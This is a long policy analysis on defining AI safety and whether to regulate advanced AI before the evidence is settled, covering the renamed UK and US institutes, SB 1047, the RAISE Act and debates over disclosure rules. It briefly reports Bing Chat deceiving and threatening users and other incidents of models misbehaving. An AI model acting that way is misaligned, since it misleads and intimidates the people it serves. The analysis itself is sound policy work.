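This list includes existential risk, which is awkward for some critics of the broad view. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that for most of the previous decade the phrase "AI safety" had been associated with a small group of people worried about catastrophe. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making banks' loan decisions fair, because different problems need different thinking. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's AI rights blueprint, replied that safety research had always been broad and that other people were trying to narrow it. Each side accused the other of changing the meaning.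 The use of the term in safety engineering partly supports both sides, but the history of a word does not determine what a law should cover.

Fearnley and Habli warn that the concept of safety could become overloaded. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that an international declaration on AI safety had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti asks readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. The broadening of the concept has also divided researchers, since some who work on reliable systems do not want to be associated with the movements that focus on extinction. A vague concept can also help companies pass off general improvements in a model as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing.

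Fearnley and Habli also see benefits in the broader meaning, since developers who consider more kinds of harm get a fuller picture of how risks interact. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases more than sixty years ago, and most still deal with physical harm. Once "safe" can mean many things, a developer has to state which harms its safety case covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the benefits outweigh the costs.

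The overload objection is convincing for agencies, because few inspectors could assess both nerve agents and loan decisions, but less so for laws. A legislature can list several harms and assign each to a different body, as many countries already do with workplace injuries and discrimination. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, gave Albergotti similar advice, that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. A rule against discrimination in hiring could then have its own test and deadline, even before researchers agree on what "safe" means.

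### What ethics and safety researchers have in common

Researchers who study discrimination usually call their field AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), first released in March 2026 and since revised, compared it with AI safety using 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two authors labelled the risks and remedies in each paper from its title and abstract.

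AI ethics and AI safety researchers study many of the same problems, including models whose decisions nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, poorly documented training data, weak governance and malicious use. Both also look for ways to teach AI systems human values. However, they often have different purposes. When a model is used on data that differs from its training data, ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair, while safety researchers ask whether it still works. Some topics get much attention in only one field, such as people's inability to challenge automated decisions in ethics and AI systems that improve themselves in safety.

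Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model read the papers and score how seriously each dealt with the other field. It classified 95.4% of them as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 combined them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Such attacks were rare in both fields, but more than four times as common in ethics papers (1.48%) as in safety papers (0.34%).

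The 95.4% figure is not in itself alarming, because many of these papers must be about one technical problem, and such papers usually have no reason to discuss another field. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the language model was only 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

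Among the 163 papers that did engage, about three-quarters in each field dealt with what evidence is needed to support a claim that a system is safe. This is the most useful finding for regulation because it suggests that people who disagree about which harms matter most may still agree that a particular test is too weak to rely on.

The two fields' safeguards can also interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups. A law that required testing only for toxic language could reward developers for changes that make discrimination worse. Yet none of the 59 papers that combined the fields worked on making models resist attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

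### How official definitions changed

Governments began with a broad definition of AI safety. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined it as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. These harms could be physical, psychological, social or economic, and could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world. The new institute planned early evaluations in four areas: misuse, loss of control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

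American usage was just as broad. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity, as Wang notes. According to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), the US AI Safety Institute was to work on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. That same month, NAIAC urged the institute to treat safety as "an expansive field".

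On 14 February 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would focus not on bias or freedom of speech but on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would gain a new team for criminal misuse. In the same announcement, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". He told the UK Parliament in a written statement that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". His account is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which included testing for bias, unless the institute had never done much of that testing.

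Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was one of the critics in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the department was dealing with bias in other ways. It was supporting the development of remedies through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and working on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly. These programmes may be useful, but helping people develop remedies for bias is different from testing the most advanced models for discrimination before release.

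The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the centre's evaluations of national security risks would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre would also examine rival countries' AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence. Individual rights no longer appeared among its tasks.

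Neither government simply replaced the broad view with the catastrophe view. The British institute kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which harm people one at a time, but dropped bias. In his letter, Kyle also took seriously the possibility that the models themselves could be dangerous, whereas the American list did not mention loss of control. Politics probably explains part of the pattern. In 2024, Albergotti reported a fear that if safety included issues such as bias, conservatives would see it as "woke AI". A year later, Lutnick complained of "censorship" when announcing the new centre. His complaint is consistent with that fear, but it does not show that a narrower definition would have protected the American institute.

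The announcements set out plans, so they are weak evidence of how much testing changed afterwards. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published soon after the British renaming, a researcher at the security company HackerOne said that some safety work, such as preventing AI-generated child abuse images, seemed to be continuing. The renaming did not change discrimination law, since the British institute was never a regulator and had said from the start that it would not declare any system safe. But the institute moved from its broad definition to its new remit in fifteen months, less time than European standards bodies have already spent on standards for the AI Act. A law that defined safety by reference to the institute's work would have changed meaning in that time without a vote.

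## The case for stronger evidence before binding rules

Many people who think AI can do serious harm still oppose writing a test or a threshold into law while researchers disagree about what it measures. They argue that the more a rule costs and the harder it would be to undo, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

If legislators choose the wrong measure, companies spend money on a test that protects nobody, and the public may trust a product more because it passed. The mistake can last, because companies that have already paid to comply have little reason to want a cheaper rule for newcomers, and few politicians want to repeal a safety law.

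In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation tends to create fixed categories. A law might classify all insurance uses of AI as high-risk, although an insurer may use AI to read scanned forms as well as to decide claims. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions may discourage companies from trying new kinds of partial human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor still support rules that would help whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous, and they call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one.

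### The 2024 proposal

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published on 24 September 2024 by seventeen researchers (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues), is the best-known statement of the argument. They included Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the White House's AI rights blueprint, so the group did not consider AI harmless. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but they did not define either phrase. "Highly committal" most naturally means expensive or hard to reverse, but a legislator would still have to guess how much evidence is enough.

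Bommasani and colleagues proposed four milestones. Researchers would first list the ways AI could cause harm, and then study the marginal risk of each. Next they would list the policies governments could adopt. Finally they would write a blueprint that matches conditions to responses. Under such a blueprint, for example, a developer might have to restrict access to a model that helps novices make a pathogen far more often than they could without it.

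The blueprint is the most attractive part of the proposal, because people can agree on what to do in an emergency even if they disagree about whether it will happen. The seventeen researchers set no dates and did not say who would decide that a condition had been met. The dispute between METR and Anthropic over a doubling of the pace of research suggests that deciding whether a condition has been met can be as hard as agreeing on the blueprint.

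### Marginal risk as a test for regulation

Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to compare AI with existing technologies such as internet search engines. If a poisoner can use a search engine to find the same recipe a chatbot would give in ten minutes, a rule about chatbots will prevent few poisonings. The case for regulating the chatbot is stronger if people succeed much more often with it than with a search engine.

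The comparison should give the number of people harmed, not just a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in heart-attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark-attack deaths. In a country with 100,000 heart-attack deaths and 20 shark-attack deaths a year, the first would mean 5,000 more deaths and the second would mean one more.

The result also depends on the baseline. Search engines are a fairly fixed baseline, but AI companies have used several others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and competitors' models. European transport regulators use a similar comparison when they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

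A baseline that moves with each new model can hide a large increase in total risk. Suppose criminals carried out 100 serious cyberattacks a year before AI, and each new model raises the total by 5%. Every model would pass a rule that allowed a 5% increase over the risk from models already available, but after fifteen models there would be about 208 attacks a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this comparison "a slippery slope" when developers apply it to successive open-weight releases. A company may also be wrong to think it can safely drop a safeguard because a rival has. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that accidents such as harmful health advice tend to increase with the number of users, so two careless companies will probably cause more of them than one.

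A law could avoid the drift by fixing the baseline, for instance at 2023 technology, but the comparison would become harder each year because researchers would have to measure how well people manage without tools that nearly everyone now uses.

Loss of control has no baseline, because no AI system could escape human control in a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out how to estimate other risks. Modellers first estimate how often a harm happens without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert review, and then estimate how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same approach to attacks such as phishing and ransomware. This is progress towards the second milestone, though the results still rely heavily on experts' estimates. In November 2026, however,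 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with such baselines.

That finding supports both sides. Sceptics can say that legislators still lack the evidence for a strict rule, while legislators who want to act sooner can reply that two years of voluntary requests did not produce that evidence.

### How the argument was used against SB 1047

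Bommasani and colleagues cited the fight over California's SB 1047, which had passed both chambers easily, as an example of experts disagreeing about evidence. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to disclose how they prevented large-scale harms and when they would shut a model down, and would have been liable for catastrophic harm. A new state board would have overseen them.

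Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, on 7 August 2024. Lofgren objected that the bill tied firms' duties and liability to guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren called these "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science". She also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people. Eight California Democrats, including Lofgren, made similar points to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August.

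Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the California State Assembly that safety researchers disagreed significantly about "scope, taxonomies, and definitions", and that such a restrictive law therefore had no evidentiary basis. They did support some of the bill, including its whistleblower protection and a new public reporting requirement.

The objection about missing guidance is a good one, since a firm cannot follow guidance that nobody has written. Disagreement over definitions is a weaker reason to have no law. Researchers can disagree about whether biased hiring is a safety problem and still agree that a company should say how it prevents its model from helping to make nerve gas. The lack of past mass casualties also proves little about such a rare event. The members of Congress also feared that developers would stop releasing open-source models, that companies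 would leave California, and that a state would get ahead of federal policy, so it is hard to know how much the argument from evidence mattered.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September for somewhat different reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to choosing models by cost and size. He argued that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also have applied strict standards to basic tasks performed by large models, even in low-risk settings. His argument that the bill used a poor measure would still apply if everyone agreed about the size of the danger.

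Newsom also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and that safety protocols "must be adopted". He wanted them to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, but did not say what the analysis would have to show before he would sign a bill. He was more willing to act on harms that had already happened, and in the same month he signed 17 other AI bills, some of them about deepfakes.

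On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that three experts, Tino Cuéllar, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Fei-Fei Li, would help develop guardrails. Li had signed the seventeen researchers' proposal five days earlier. Wiener complained that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. California has since passed SB 53, a disclosure law that sets no pass level for models.

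### Can anyone estimate the risk of catastrophe?

Legislators have no record of how often a harm occurs if it has never happened, so they may turn to forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argued against relying on such forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), which considers three ways of justifying a probability.

Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events to count, so its probability can't be estimated the way an insurer predicts car accidents from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid without having seen one hit because they have a physical theory and records of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament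 in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%.

One might trust whoever has the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this fails for rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every risk smaller than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. Under a common scoring rule, the expected difference on those events is itself only about 0.01, so the average difference per forecast is roughly

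0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Luck affects forecasters' scores far more than exaggerating a very small risk does. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that a forecaster who exaggerates such risks is worse than one who doesn't, so someone with an excellent record could still overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of numerical estimates of catastrophic risk. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They also think that restrictions would probably make catastrophe *more* likely. A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay gives a partial answer. If only a few companies may build powerful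 models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. This mechanism is plausible, but it does not show that restrictions would add more danger than they prevent.

In a reply for Lawfare, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. Some regulators do have numbers. In the British nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. But if governments had always waited for figures like that, they would have left many serious dangers unregulated. Tokson admits that AI is more uncertain than his other examples.

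Tokson also thinks forecasters can break the problem into parts by estimating the chance that someone builds AI far more capable than people, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that it then wipes us out, and multiplying the three. Each part has some precedent, such as the species that humans have driven to extinction. Splitting up a forecast makes it easier to criticise, but not necessarily more precise. If each of the three chances could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the product could range from 0.1% to 12.5%.

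When the probabilities are this vague, Tokson recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. He regarded SB 1047 as a small step in that direction. Maximin gives a clear answer only if regulation cannot increase the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some restrictions could. Tokson would also apply it only to "nontrivial" risks, which requires a rough idea of their probability. He makes a convincing case that uncertainty alone is no reason to reject a rule, but he has not shown that restricting AI is the safer choice.

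### The cost of waiting: an illustration

A calculation with invented numbers can show where the two sides disagree. A legislature can impose a safety standard now or wait two years for better research, as the EU in effect did when it postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. The standard available today has a 50% chance of being wrong, in which case it would protect nobody, cost $200 million a year and take five years to remove. After two years of waiting, the legislature would certainly have the right one.

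The expected cost of acting now is the chance of error times the cost of the error:

0.5 × $200 million × 5 = $500 million.

The expected cost of waiting is the chance that today's standard was right after all, times the harm it would have prevented in those two years. If a right standard prevents harm worth *B* a year, this comes to

0.5 × *B* × 2 = *B*.

The legislature should act now if the right standard would prevent more than $500 million of harm a year. For fraud, investigators could estimate this amount, *B*, from police and bank records. If *B* were $100 million, the legislature should wait.

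Suppose the standard is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, and that a correct standard would remove a tenth of the risk. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, *B* is $1 billion and waiting is a mistake. If the chance is 0.01%, *B* is $10 million and acting now is a mistake. The break-even point is 0.5%. It also depends on other inputs, and rises ninefold if the chance of error goes from 25% to 75%. But the forecasts in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of more than a hundred, so the probability of catastrophe will usually decide the result, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody knows that probability.

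Legislators have more control over the cost of being wrong. Suppose they choose a disclosure rule that costs $10 million a year and that they can repeal after one year. Because it would protect people less, assume it removes only a hundredth of the risk. The expected cost of a mistake falls to $5 million, and acting now makes sense if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.05%, a tenth of the earlier threshold. This is the reason to ask for more evidence when a rule commits legislators to more. It also suggests that a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, can partly make up for weak evidence.

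Cost-benefit analysis requires putting a monetary value on catastrophe, which becomes absurd for human extinction. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, almost any rule is worth almost any cost, reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager. Ziosi and colleagues note that the method works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can put a price on the harms. Planners for climate change and natural disasters sometimes use "robust decision making" instead, which tests each option against many possible futures, but hardly anyone has tried this for advanced AI.

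The assumption most favorable to waiting is that two years would produce the right standard. If researchers still disagreed then, the legislature would face the same 50% chance of error and would have lost two years of possible protection. The case for waiting therefore depends on someone producing evidence in the meantime.

### From waiting for evidence to requiring it

In July 2025 the same seventeen researchers published a second article, together with Cuéllar, Chayes and Scott Singer. This time they mainly argued that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large AI companies tell the public more about their safety practices, and track the harm AI does once it is in use. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who may have to break a company's terms of service by jailbreaking a model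 to test it.

The 2024 proposal already contained some of this, but it treated transparency largely as a subject for further study. By 2025 the researchers thought transparency should be compulsory. They no longer asked for a high standard of evidence before highly committal policy, and they acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty to hold off regulation. Stephen Casper and co-authors had raised the same danger in a reply to the 2024 proposal.

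The change answers much of the complaint about waiting, because disclosure and incident reporting are useful even if researchers never agree on what safety is. It doesn't settle the hardest case, which is what evidence would justify an outcome rule, such as a minimum rate of refusing requests for help with fraud. The twenty authors mostly recommended process rules and did not say what that evidence would be. They still favored matching responses to evidence in advance, but left that work for the future.

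Bommasani and Narayanan returned to the subject on 10 November 2026, when they and Kapoor announced a new research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on people and institutions. They criticise both those who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. Their priority is what they call the most neglected defence, resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

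Kapoor and colleagues also want better evidence on whether AI can take over AI research, partly as an early warning. Most tests of this ability use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the researchers see a growing gap between AI's results on such tasks and on open-ended work. In their first experiments, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which would give a series of results to any legislature that wanted to tie a rule to this ability. The legislature would still have to decide which result should trigger the rule.

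## The case for regulating before the science is settled

The companies that build advanced AI hold much of the best evidence about it, and they have little reason to share findings that might lead to stricter rules. A legislature that waits for better evidence may therefore not get it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that ignorance about AI is often a reason to regulate sooner. It supports using evidence in policy but objects to holding every rule to a high standard of proof, including rules that would uncover evidence.

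### Why the available evidence may mislead

Companies choose what to disclose about their AI systems. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it was sometimes deceptive and even threatened them. It could not directly hurt anyone. Microsoft never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind this behaviour, though such a report might have helped other developers avoid it.

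When disclosure is voluntary, a company's silence is very weak evidence that its tests found no serious failures. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company saw a serious failure in its internal tests, and that companies report only one in ten such failures. If this company reports nothing, the chance that it saw a failure falls only to 28%. If the law required reports and companies disclosed nine in ten failures, silence would lower the chance to about 4%.

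Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Testers can check whether a model makes hostile statements about an ethnic group, and developers can train it not to. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained this way still described different groups in subtly biased ways. A legislature that relied on the test for hostile statements might wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

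Past experience is a poor guide to harms that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight, it would have had a 39% chance of completing nine in a row. Missing evidence was only part of the problem, though. Casper and colleagues write that the good record led engineers to neglect safety warnings, and a disclosure rule would not necessarily have changed that.

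Finally, the companies that regulation would affect conduct or fund much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. In a blog version of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they accuse some industry papers of safetywashing.

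This last argument is the weakest of the four, because counts of papers and grants show that companies could influence research but not how much they have changed its results. Companies also do not always hide bad news. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Still, outsiders learned of these decisions because the companies chose to announce them.

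### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish "process" regulation, which limits how developers do their work, from "substantive" regulation, which limits what they can do with their systems. In the food industry, a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. Substantive regulation includes both outcome rules, such as a minimum refusal rate, and bans on using a model for a particular purpose, however well it performs.

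They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they consider it a reason not to postpone process regulation, because a government that knows less gains more from making developers document and report what they know. Their position is closer to that of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 proposal than their paper's title suggests. Those researchers wanted strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and by 2025 they too supported mandatory transparency.

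The paper lists 15 policy objectives that would produce evidence whichever risk turned out to matter most. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, including models they never release. They would report on their own risk assessments, have an independent party assess the risks as well, monitor the effects of their models after release and report serious incidents promptly. They would also document their use of computing power and any procedures for shutting a model down. The authorities would see full versions of these documents, and the public would see redacted ones. Other objectives include protection for whistleblowers and government institutes that study AI risks.

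One reason to make documentation compulsory is that companies can get into legal trouble for writing down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's advice about an engineer whose email to a supervisor about a possible design fault later helps the other side in a lawsuit. A company that follows such advice will discourage employees from sending such emails. If every developer had to document risks, failing to do so would itself be an offence, and courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors.

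Casper and colleagues consider the cost of extra paperwork "practically negligible" next to the risks. That is plausible for registration but less so for an independent assessment of a complex model. They point out that major developers have already promised to do much of this work, which addresses the concern about cost for OpenAI but not for a small company. Some of the 15 objectives also depend on unsettled science. Labelling AI-generated content, for example, relies partly on watermarks, which Elizabeth Kelly described as easy to tamper with.

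Critics might also worry that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that it could, but only if the information persuaded policymakers, which they argue is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

### How seven jurisdictions compared

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked how many of their 15 objectives seven jurisdictions had adopted.

| Jurisdiction | Fully adopted | Partly adopted or proposed |
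|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 7 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 |
| United States | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |

The United States and the United Kingdom, where several of the leading developers are based, had fully achieved only one objective, establishing a government institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documentation.

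The scores for Brazil and Canada were too high even then. Casper and colleagues treated Brazil's AI bill as law, but only the Senate had passed it, and Canada's bill had lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The American score is now too low, at least for some states. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks.

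A count of duties is also a poor measure of how much regulators learn from them. The EU gets full marks for incident reporting, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the most authoritative interpretations of that duty come from Commission guidelines and a voluntary code, neither of which binds companies or courts. A company could therefore dispute whether it must report a cybersecurity breach.

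### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often asked for more evidence to delay regulation. Drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased research, then told the public that there was not enough evidence to act. The paper invites readers to guess the sources of three similar statements, which came from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action by Fred Singer, and the 2024 letter from Lofgren and other members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

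The wording is very similar, but an honest person who lacked evidence would say much the same thing. The important difference is that a year before the doctor testified, the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and researchers could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can make such a comparison for an AI system that escapes human control.

The ozone layer is a closer match because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look. But those scientists had a chemical theory of how the damage would occur, while researchers have no comparable theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe. The danger was also real in all four of the paper's cases. People also ask for more evidence about dangers that turn out to be small, but the paper examines no such case, so it cannot show how often the request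 is a delaying tactic.

The AI industry also behaves somewhat differently from the tobacco industry. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on their own technology. Others in the industry want governments to wait. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI.

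The comparison with tobacco works best as a warning about private evidence. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company play down the dangers of smoking before breaking with it. Green later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Like tobacco companies before them, AI companies know things about their products that regulators do not, as METR found when Anthropic redacted more than half of its most informative evidence. This is a strong argument for compulsory disclosure, but it does not show that any particular limit on AI is justified.

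#### The conflict-of-interest charge

Casper and colleagues also allege that five of the 2024 proposal's seventeen signatories had undisclosed affiliations with companies that AI regulation might affect. The five included a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of companies such as Databricks and World Labs. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five, later helped Newsom's office develop guardrails.

In October 2024, the month after publication, a note was added to the proposal stating that "several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation" and that the piece reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that the conflicts of interest were still undisclosed because the note did not identify the affiliations.

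Casper and colleagues are right about the note, because a policymaker who read it could not tell which signatories had a financial interest or what that interest was. But a conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, and does not refute it. The same seventeen people asked for compulsory transparency the following year, which suggests they did not want to keep information from regulators. The dispute does not seem to have been very bitter, since Casper and colleagues thank two of the seventeen for helpful discussions.

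### Waiting for evidence that nobody has to provide

In the earlier calculation, today's safety standard had a 50% chance of being wrong, so imposing it immediately had an expected cost of $500 million. Waiting two years cost only $100 million if the right standard would prevent $100 million of fraud a year, but that figure assumed the legislature would know the right standard by then.

Now suppose the evidence needed to tell which standard is right exists only in companies' internal records, which no law requires them to share. After two years, the chance of error is still 50%. If legislators still expect an answer within another two years, the same calculation favors waiting again. They could repeat this mistake indefinitely, at an expected cost of $50 million a year in fraud that today's standard might have prevented.

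Legislators can escape by requiring disclosure first. If the disclosure rule cost $10 million a year and revealed the right standard after two years, the total expected cost would be

$20 million + $100 million = $120 million.

This is slightly more than the cost of waiting for evidence that arrives by itself, but much less than the $500 million cost of acting at once. Disclosure may be less informative than that. If it reduced the chance of error only to 25%, the risk of choosing the wrong standard would add $250 million in expected costs, for a total of $370 million. Requiring disclosure first would still be the best choice.

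The answer changes if the standard would prevent more harm, such as $400 million a year. Requiring disclosure first would then cost $420 million if it revealed the right standard, but $670 million if it only halved the chance of error. In the second case, the legislature should impose today's standard immediately and could require disclosure at the same time.

Some evidence appears even when no law requires it. Academics test public models, journalists investigate accidents, and Anthropic voluntarily let METR study its internal data. But a legislature that postpones a rule should at least be able to say who will produce the missing evidence and why they would do so.

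### Are early duties too vague to follow?

If researchers have not agreed on how to make AI safe, a law passed now may have to use broad language. The version of New York's RAISE Act that reached the governor in 2025, for example, required developers to adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The bill applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training, and they also had to publish a safety protocol. The state's attorney general could sue developers that did not comply for $10 million to $30 million.

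The commentator Kevin Frazier objected that terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. If a company cannot tell what the law requires, it may spend too much on precautions or be punished for an honest mistake.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib (2025) replied that this objection to vague terms would apply to any law, since all laws contain some. Salib, who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, added that open-ended duties have an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions. Under the RAISE Act, companies could choose, from thousands of possible safeguards, the ones that least hindered innovation. If the legislature had prescribed one safeguard and researchers had then found a better one, companies would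 have had to keep using the old one until the law changed.

Salib is right that vagueness alone is not enough to condemn a law, but some vague duties are much easier to follow than others. Drivers must take reasonable care, and they can learn what that means from a long history of court decisions and from how other people drive. AI developers have hardly any court decisions to consult. Casper and colleagues' proposal to let courts compare developers' documentation would help because a company could see what its competitors do, though it would help less if those competitors were all careless.

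Vagueness is also a bigger problem for some duties than for others. A company can publish a safety protocol even if researchers disagree about what safety is, but it cannot be sure that its safeguards are "appropriate". Lofgren's objection that SB 1047 relied on guidance that did not yet exist raises a different problem, because a company can try to interpret a broad word but cannot follow guidance that has not been written.

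Salib also argued that critics should compare a bill with its realistic alternatives. In June 2025, no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risks, and Salib saw little chance of one from Congress, so rejecting an imperfect bill probably meant having no law. Now that California and New York have such laws, legislators elsewhere can copy or try to improve on them, so rejecting a bad bill does less harm.

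### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

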